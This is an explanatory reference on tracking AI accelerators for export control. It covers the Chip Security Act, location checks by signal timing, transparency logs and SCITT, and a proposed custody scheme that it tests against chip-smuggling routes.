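For a repairer, identity checks therefore carry a legal risk. Suppose a workshop in Ohio reads a GPU's certificate and learns from the maker that the GPU was last recorded in a diverted shipment. The workshop can no longer repair or return it without permission from Commerce. An honest second-hand owner faces the same problem and could be left with an expensive GPU that they cannot legally use or sell. Some people will respond by not checking. The rule on deliberate avoidance gives them a reason to check, but it is much easier to enforce if checks are routine, because skipping a routine check is itself suspicious.

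### Proposals for a registry

Researchers wanted registries of AI chips before Congress took up the idea. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed a way to verify international rules on training large AI models. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training for inspectors to examine later. The method fails if a country can train models on chips the inspectors don't know about, so Shavit also proposed monitoring the supply chain to prevent anyone from building up a large stock of untracked chips.

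Under that plan, the inspecting body would have to learn of every resale. It would also need proof that scrapped chips no longer worked, because an owner could otherwise report 1,000 as destroyed and secretly train models on them. A repair that kept the die would require little change to the registry, but a replacement die would need a new entry so that the repair didn't create an untracked chip.

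*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers of the think tank CNAS, proposes building more of the enforcement into the chip. A security module on the chip would check for approved firmware and a valid operating licence, which the maker or a regulator would renew periodically. A secret resale would be hard to sustain because the new holder would eventually need a renewal. Falsely reporting a chip as scrapped would achieve little if the issuer stopped renewing the licences of chips reported as destroyed. A replacement die would need its own licence, so the issuer would learn about that repair but not about a new fan or memory chip.

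Whoever renews the licences could block a legitimate resale, as a device's maker can by withholding a BRSKI voucher. A fault in the renewal service could also disable thousands of chips in lawful use.

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Each GPU would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The current Act is milder, as its June amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch or anything else that hinders a chip's functions. Commerce could therefore learn that a chip was in China and still be unable to turn it off.

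IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers how the Commerce Department could verify a chip's location, end user and end use. A resale changes the user and perhaps the other two, so someone would have to check the buyer each time. An ordinary repair changes none of them. But if a repair replaces the die, a registry has to transfer the old chip's approved location, user and use to the new key, and it needs a rule for who can authorise the transfer.

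Commerce can also write such duties into individual export licences without a new law. Semafor reported on negotiations in January 2026 over H200 exports to China, according to a summary by Freedom Bunker. The draft terms would have required sellers to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips, and they included conditions for the end of a chip's life. NVIDIA reportedly sought to raise the threshold to tens of thousands of chips and to limit the end-of-life conditions to chips already under export controls. Hsu's first order, for more than 7,000 GPUs, would have exceeded the draft threshold but not the one NVIDIA proposed.

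### Can a chip prove where it is?

The location signal, or "ping", depends more directly on a chip's identity than the other mechanisms in the June amendment. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a fresh challenge to sign, as in attestation, and measures how long the reply takes.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. This sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be:

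maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer. Relaying the message through a computer in Singapore wouldn't make the chip appear closer, because a relay can only add delay. The test locates the die that signs the reply, so new labels and donor boards would not disguise its position. The main ways to cheat are to extract the private key and answer from somewhere else, or to prevent the chip from answering at all.

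In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the association had also joined TechNet and other industry groups in a letter that called the requirements "burdensome" and urged Congress to wait for a full review of feasibility and standards.

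Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, disagrees. In May 2025 he told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. In November 2026 Foster said that NVIDIA representatives had privately responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

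Former congressional staffers remember the opposite, telling Semafor that in 2025 NVIDIA had said the requirement couldn't be met without entirely new technology, and that tracking would be easy to fool even with that technology. Each account is one side's memory of a private conversation, and Foster has an interest in the bill's success. NVIDIA's products are better evidence. The company announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, a year before making it compulsory for some overseas customers, and confirmed that the software could indicate which country a chip was in.

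The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, adds that working prototypes exist on H100s and that chips already send their operators data on temperature and power use. It objects to the trade associations' demand that developers first validate the technology at global scale, which nobody can do without deploying it. The argument is fair, but a government could begin with one region or one large operator, and the June amendment would let Commerce do so.

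Whether locating a chip is feasible depends largely on whether its holder cooperates. NVIDIA can evidently locate chips for customers who install its software and leave it running. Locating a chip whose holder wants to hide it is much harder, and a prototype on a cooperative machine is little evidence that it can be done. The claim of infeasibility is therefore weak for the lawful market, but the warning about spoofing still needs an answer. A smuggler can also leave the chip offline, and Commerce would then know only that it had stopped responding, which could also mean it had broken down.

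The cost objection looks weaker. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found in September 2026 that location signals were the cheapest of the Act's options. This is plausible for an operator with thousands of GPUs, because an automatic check costs little to repeat, while an inspection needs people on site.

### Foreign buyers

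NVIDIA worries that it could lose market share because overseas customers won't trust chips that report to the United States, according to Transformer, which notes that the Chinese government also opposes location checks. NVIDIA's chief security officer argued in August 2025 that back doors and kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers.

Transformer replies that neither feature is needed to measure delays or required by the Act. The June amendment also lets Commerce adapt its rules for countries with privacy laws or laws that keep data within their borders. It doesn't direct Commerce to require new hardware for location checks or anything that would seriously weaken a chip's cybersecurity. Foreign buyers who accept the checks might get easier access to chips, because Commerce would have to consider recommending looser export limits for products with security mechanisms.

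These safeguards address fears of sabotage better than fears of surveillance. A foreign company would still be giving the US government a list of its accelerators and their locations. The company might reasonably consider that list a commercial secret, and its own government might consider it a strategic one. The amendment applies existing confidentiality rules for export information to the information Commerce collects. These rules would help keep the list from competitors, but they could also prevent an honest second-hand buyer from finding out whether Commerce had recorded a particular GPU as diverted. Commerce could offer a service that answers yes or no about a single certificate without revealing who had held the GPU, but the amendment doesn't create one.

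## What the cases share, applied to one accelerator

Together, these systems contain most of what an accelerator's custody record would need, though none tracks a device from manufacture to disposal.

| System | What stays constant | What changes at transfer | Who authorises it | Does history survive? | How repair appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO Device Onboard | Attestation key | Voucher, GUID and secret | Current holder | No, each onboarding starts a new voucher | No entry; a wiped device needs a new voucher |
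| BRSKI | Factory identity | The network the device trusts | Maker | Yes, in the maker's log, without names | No entry |
| TPM | Endorsement key | Owner's keys and passwords | Anyone with the lockout password or firmware access | No | No entry |
| OpenTitan | Creator identity | Owner's keys and firmware | Current owner | Only in companies' own registries | A return to the maker ends the identity |
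| Caliptra | Device identity | Owner's keys | Current owner, or the vendor in some cases | Only a count of changes | No entry |
| Platform certificates | Link to the root of trust | Nothing | No transfer step | Yes, if the holder keeps every delta | Delta certificate |
| Intel servers | Each processor's own key | Shared platform keys, after a reset | Intel registers the new platform | No | Intel approves additions but doesn't learn of removals |
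| Windows Autopilot | Hardware hash | Company registration | Registered company, or support staff | The old registration stays until somebody releases it | New hash after a new motherboard |
| iPhone parts | Part's identifier | Account lock | Previous owner | Latest service only | Genuine, used or unknown |
| Aircraft parts | Serial number | Holder of the file | Seller signs the status | Yes, if nobody loses the papers | Release certificate |

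In every row, something from the factory survives an ordinary sale, so a custody record should use it as the index. Most systems that control a transfer discard the history. Platform certificates and aircraft files keep a history but don't control the transfer, and a holder can leave entries out of either. BRSKI controls transfers and keeps a history, but the manufacturer must approve every sale.

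### A custody scheme for accelerators

The scheme below is this reference's own construction. It combines parts that exist separately, and nobody has tested the combination. It has five elements:

- **A permanent chip key.** The maker registers each die's public key with the model and the printed serial number.
- **Transfers with two signatures.** Seller and buyer both sign, and the accelerator signs a fresh random number that the buyer has chosen.
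- **Component-change records.** Whoever swaps a module signs a delta certificate that names the old and new keys.
- **Repairer sign-off.** A workshop lists the keys it received and the keys it sent back, and signs for the work in between.
- **Proof of destruction.** A recycler and an independent witness sign that they saw someone crush the die. If the chip still works, it first signs a challenge.

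For a sale, the record is:

transfer record = signatures of seller and buyer on (hash of the accelerator's previous record, its public key, seller, buyer, date, site, its answer to the challenge)

An FDO voucher entry needs only the seller's signature, so a seller could assign hardware to a company that never received it. A buyer's signature makes the buyer answerable for what happens to the hardware next. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise proposes that responsibility for a diverted chip fall on the latest holder in the chain.

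A case from November 2026 shows where such a chain would help. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 restricted NVIDIA chips in a Shanghai data centre to a Malaysian customer, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte says it had the required export permits and an agreement barring resale to restricted destinations. It did not name the customer but has asked it to explain. Under the scheme, that customer would remain the responsible holder unless it could produce the next company's signature.

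The Malaysian government has admitted that it lacks specific laws to stop such re-exports, so a signature might expose a Malaysian company without leading to a penalty there.

### How a transparency log exposes a rewritten history

If each holder stores its own records, it can leave out inconvenient ones, and if the maker stores them all, a dishonest employee can edit the database. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for a "tamper-proof" central registry of chip ownership, transfers and locations. A transparency log gives slightly weaker protection because its operator can still tamper with it, though others can detect the change.

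Websites already have a system of this kind. A browser trusts certificates from many authorities, and any of them could wrongly issue a certificate for a bank's website. In Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and a bank can watch the logs for certificates it didn't request. In *RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe version 2.0, which the IETF published as an experimental protocol, and note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

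The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure in which each hash covers the two hashes below it. With seven records, R1 to R7, the operator computes a hash for each one (h1 to h7) and combines them:

h12 = hash (h1, h2), h34 = hash (h3, h4), h56 = hash (h5, h6)

h1234 = hash (h12, h34), h567 = hash (h56, h7)

root = hash (h1234, h567)

The operator signs the root and publishes it. To prove that R4 is in the log, the operator supplies only h3, h12 and h567. A buyer who has R4 can compute h4, then h34, h1234 and the root, and check that this root matches the published one. For a log of a million records, the proof needs about 20 hashes.

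A second kind of proof covers the log's growth. Suppose an auditor saved the root, h1234, when the log had four records. When the log reaches seven records, the operator supplies h567, and the auditor checks that combining it with the saved h1234 gives the new root.

Suppose R3 recorded a sale to a shell company and the operator secretly changed the buyer's name. This would change h3, h34 and h1234, and the operator could not feasibly find a substitute for h567 that made the auditor's saved value fit the new root. The auditor would know that somebody had altered an early record, but couldn't tell which one from the failed proof alone.

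A dishonest operator could instead keep two versions of the log and show regulators one and buyers the other. Laurie and colleagues warn that their auditing methods don't prevent this, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. For accelerators, the regulator, makers and large operators could compare their saved roots every day, and two different roots for logs of the same size would expose the deception.

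### From certificates to supply chains

The IETF's Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) project generalises this approach. In *RFC 9943*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues set out an architecture for logging signed statements about products. Their examples concern software, but they say the design also applies to hardware.

Each SCITT statement has one issuer, so a sale with two signatures needs two statements. If company C sells accelerator G5 to company D:

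1. C signs a release that names C as the issuer and G5's key as the subject.
2. The log service checks C's signature and applies its registration policy. For this scheme, the policy would require C to be G5's current holder.
3. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the log contains it.
4. D signs an acceptance that includes the hash of C's release, and registers it in the same way.
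5. Once the log contains both statements, D becomes the holder.

Anyone who trusts the service's key can check a receipt offline, which suits a closed data centre. The service must also log its registration policy, so auditors can repeat the checks it made at the time.

Registration proves who made a statement but not that the statement is true. Issuers can also withhold statements. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise against accepting any statement without a receipt from a trusted service. A buyer who followed this advice would refuse a repair certificate that had no receipt, but couldn't detect a repair that the seller had neither registered nor disclosed.

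Some of the supporting standards were unfinished in late 2026. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* lists the specification for software interfaces as still in editing, and a format for one type of receipt as awaiting a decision on 17 December.

### One accelerator from the factory to its second owner

Suppose A makes accelerator G5, B builds it into a server, and C uses the server until G5 fails. A replaces G5 under warranty, has workshop W refurbish G5, and sells it to D.

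| Event | Main content of the record | Signatures | G5's holder afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | G5's key, model and printed serial number | A | A |
| Sale to the server builder | Transfer of G5 | A and B; G5 answers B's challenge | B |
| Installation | Platform certificate listing G5 and seven other modules | B | B |
| Sale of the server | Transfer of the server and all eight modules | B and C; all eight modules answer | C |
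| Module failure | Delta certificate: G5 removed, G9 added | C's technician; G9 answers | C |
| Warranty return | Transfers from C to B and from B to A | C and B, then B and A; G5 answers if it can | A |
| Arrival at the workshop | List of keys and faults | A and W | W |
| Refurbishment | Work done, test results and keys sent back | W and A; G5 answers | A |
| Resale | Transfer of G5 | A and D; G5 answers D's challenge | D |

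G9 has its own series of records, including a transfer from A to C before the technician fits it. D can follow the hashes in G5's records back to the factory and check a receipt for each one. D can also see from the delta certificate that G5 has failed once, which may lower the price.

The warranty return is the weakest step because a dead G5 can't sign anything, so B and A should mark the transfer as unverified. If W revives the module and it signs with G5's key, W can remove the mark. If it signs with another key, either somebody substituted another module or the label was already wrong, and C and B have to explain the mismatch. If the module never signs, the mark should stay in the record even after a recycler destroys the module.

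"Holder" here means the company that has taken responsibility for the device. W holds G5 during the repair, but A still owns it, so the records should state ownership separately.

### A repair that keeps the die

If W replaces a power component on G5's board, the die and its key stay the same, and W adds one repair record to G5's existing history. After a memory repair, A may also need to publish new reference values before G5 can pass attestation again.

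If W moves the die to another board, the repair record must contain both printed serial numbers and an account of what happened to the old board. It should also carry over the running time stored on that board.

### A repair that replaces the die

If the die itself has failed, W fits another one, G12, to G5's board. The scheme then needs three records:

1. W retires G5's key, and the recycler and witness prove that they destroyed the old die. A revokes its certificate.
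2. A transfer record shows how W obtained G12.
3. W and A sign a link stating that G12 replaced G5 on this board, with the date and the repair order.

The registration policy should allow each retired key only one successor. Otherwise, a workshop could use one dead accelerator to account for several new ones. The link between the retired key and its successor must also preserve both histories. If G12 inherited G5's past, a smuggler could fit a diverted die to a lawful board and give it G5's clean record. A buyer should see that the board came from C and, from G12's own records, where the die came from.

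If G5's die had failed but W couldn't destroy it immediately, W should record it as held in storage. G12 could still go into service, but G5 would stay on the list of dies W must account for.

### Accounting for 1,000 accelerators

Individual records are useful for checking one device. Adding them up shows whether any devices are missing. Suppose the maker has produced 1,000 units of a model (all the numbers in this example are invented):

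| Status | Evidence | Units |
|---|---|---|
| In service | The key has answered a fresh challenge in the past month | 940 |
| In repair | A workshop has signed for the unit | 30 |
| Proven destroyed | A recycler and a witness have signed | 20 |
| Unexplained | None of the above | 10 |
| Total made | Maker's production records | 1,000 |

unexplained = made − in service − in repair − proven destroyed = 1,000 − 940 − 30 − 20 = 10

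The ten missing units aren't necessarily in China. Some may be spares in unopened boxes, and others may have failed and been thrown away without a witness. The log records the last holder of each one, so an investigator knows whom to ask. The investigator would have reason to visit a company that bought 50 units and is missing all ten, whereas one missing unit at each of ten companies would suggest ordinary carelessness.

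The production total should count dies, because each die has its own key. When G12 replaces G5, G5 moves to "proven destroyed" and G12 moves to "in service". If the maker left spare dies out of the total, they could enter service unnoticed or be used to conceal missing units.

Having 30 units in repair at any one time implies 360 repairs a year, if a repair takes a month on average. That fits the trade estimate that GPUs need repair every two to five years. But IAPS cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications in which about 0.45 per cent needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 would need four or five replacements a year, and usually no unit would be away for replacement.

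The two figures measure different things. A workshop can repair a GPU without replacing it, and a well-run research centre probably treats its hardware better than the average second-hand owner. Still, 30 units in repair could be routine for one operator and suspicious for another. Each repair entry should have a deadline, after which the unit counts as unexplained.

### Checking the numbers

The calculation depends on an accurate production total. If a maker left chips out of it, as NVIDIA reportedly did when it disclosed its Megaspeed sales, the accounts could balance even though those chips were missing. The company that packages the dies could supply a second count.

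"In service" is harder to establish. IAPS points out that the Commerce Department's export records show cumulative shipments, not what is currently at a site. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software could supply some of the missing information, since it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that NVIDIA doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

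The same article quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying of Megaspeed's GPUs, "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one." A table like the one above would make such a claim much easier to check, especially if an outsider issued the challenges.

IAPS suggests another check, in which the registry would pick serial numbers at random and holders would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The government could lend replacements from a reserve stock. Staff would need training to spot replicas and swapped serial numbers, and under this scheme they would also challenge each chip's key.

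How well this works depends on how many chips are missing. Suppose that 10 of the 940 units "in service" are really somewhere else:

| Units missing among the 940 | Units recalled | Chance of picking at least one missing unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | About 42% |
| 10 | 200 | About 91% |
| 100 | 50 | More than 99% |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that random audits would probably be enough, since training a frontier model takes many chips. The arithmetic supports this for large diversions, but a smuggler who takes ten chips at a time from many data centres is much more likely to escape notice.

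### Testing the scheme against each laundering route

| Route | What the scheme would reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | The key and the label belong to different records | Units that nobody powers on and challenges |
| Resale through intermediaries | The last company to sign, and the declared site | A shell company that signs and then resells without a record |
| Transplanted components | A die behind another board's serial number, with no repair record | A false repair record from a corrupt workshop |
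| False scrapping | No witness, or a later answer from a "destroyed" key | A bribed witness, if the chip stays offline |
| Substitution during a warranty return | A key that differs from the one the customer signed for | A unit too damaged to answer |

The scheme is strongest against relabelling. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that someone used a hair dryer to peel serial-number stickers off NVIDIA server boxes. They couldn't have moved a chip's key to a dummy that way.

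The log is weakest against intermediaries, since it would have recorded the false customer in the Hsu case. Someone must check who owns a company before the company can sign, and check again when ownership changes.

A genuine owner can also lie about where a device is. Suppose C lawfully buys an accelerator for its Singapore data centre, ships it to Shenzhen and keeps signing monthly statements that the accelerator is in Singapore. C's signature is valid and the accelerator can answer challenges over a network link, so no rule about signatures would expose the lie.

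Timing the accelerator's answers might reveal where it is, but IAPS warns that fast private fibre links could make a chip seem closer than it is, and that an attacker who took over a timing server could falsify its measurements. A checker can avoid the fibre problem by assuming only that signals travel no faster than light, rather than at normal internet speeds, but the location is then less precise. Random recalls would be harder to evade, because C would have to get the unit back from Shenzhen within two days.

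The scheme also can't detect a prohibited customer who rents the accelerator remotely, as alleged in the Megaspeed case, because it doesn't collect information about who uses the computing power.

The log does provide evidence. IAPS explains that under current rules, NVIDIA and server makers aren't liable for what a reseller does with chips unless they know it intends to divert them, but they must investigate warning signs. A seller could check the log before each new order and ask why a customer had ten unexplained units. If it sold to that customer anyway, it would struggle to claim later that it had seen no warning.

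### Lost keys and bankrupt owners

Companies lose signing keys or have them stolen. If C loses its key, the authority that verified C's identity can verify it again and certify a new key. The log should record the change without altering old entries. If a thief has the key, the thief could sign transfers of C's accelerators. The buyer's challenge offers some protection, because the thief would also need access to each device. A delay of a few days before a large transfer takes effect would give C time to object.

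When a chip loses its own key, nobody can reissue the key, so the chip has to be retired like a failed one, with proof of destruction and a link to its replacement.

A bankrupt company may have thousands of accelerators and no staff left to sign for them. The registration policy should let a court-appointed liquidator sign on the company's behalf and attach the court order. Without this rule, lawful buyers would have no way to record a transfer, and some would buy the hardware anyway. The liquidator should challenge every unit before selling, since a failing company has a strong reason to sell equipment quietly.

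The maker can also go out of business. The IETF's *RFC 8995*, which defines BRSKI, expects makers to place their signing keys in escrow so that a specialist firm can take over the service. An accelerator maker should make the same arrangement for its records and its ability to certify replacement dies.

### Accelerators sold before the scheme began

Owners of existing H100s have no signed transfers. A late entry could combine a response signed with the chip's key, the maker's original sales record and whatever invoices the owner has. It should state that nobody has verified the chip's history between the original sale and the entry, and later entries should never remove that warning.

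If the maker sold the unit to a company in Virginia and the applicant is in Malaysia, the applicant has to explain how it got the unit. A licence might help, because since 19 November 2026 US rules have required one to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to move them within those countries, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*. For earlier moves, the registry would often have to rely on commercial papers, which a smuggler can forge.

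Most chips already in China will never enter the log, so the first reconciliation for an older model would leave many chips unaccounted for. Adding these to the figures for new models would hide any new losses. Regulators should keep separate accounts for each model and for units sold before and after the start date.

The older chips would also remain useful. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that newer training methods can combine different kinds of hardware, so a developer could use unregistered older chips to push a declared training run past a legal threshold. This weakness should fade as the chips age and fail, though good repair shops will keep them working longer.

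### Commercial privacy

SCITT can limit what a registry reveals to competitors and thieves. It allows a log to store only the hash of each statement, while the full text stays with the companies and the regulator. Each statement should include a random number, or an outsider could guess its contents by hashing likely combinations of buyers and dates until one matched.

Observers can still guess who owns hashed entries from their timing, for example if a thousand appear on the day that a cloud company opens a data centre. The operator could release entries in mixed batches to make this harder, though that would delay receipts.

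It is harder to decide which governments can read the full records. Malaysia's trade minister has urged NVIDIA to identify its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks, according to The Rakyat Post. A Malaysian company might let its own government see its holdings but object to the US government seeing them. A US regulator, however, is unlikely to trust a log it can't read. Each country could run its own log and share only the totals and the unexplained units, but the regulators would then have to trust one another's checks.

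### The maker's power to block resale

In this scheme, the maker signs when it produces a die and when a repair replaces one. An ordinary resale needs only the seller, the buyer and the log service, so the maker can't block it by withholding a signature, as it can under BRSKI. The IETF's BRSKI standard suggests fixing this by having the seller take over the maker's signing role for the next owner, but leaves the details to future work.

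A maker could still interfere in two ways. It could refuse to certify replacement dies from independent workshops, so an outside body should be able to approve the dies when the workshop has met the conditions. It could also revoke the certificate of a working accelerator. Revocation helps against theft but, as with BRSKI, encourages false theft reports.

Revocations should therefore go into the same log, with the reason and the requester's name. A theft report could suspend a certificate for 30 days, and only a court or regulator could extend the suspension. An honest buyer might lose a month's use of an expensive machine, but a former owner with a grudge couldn't disable it permanently.
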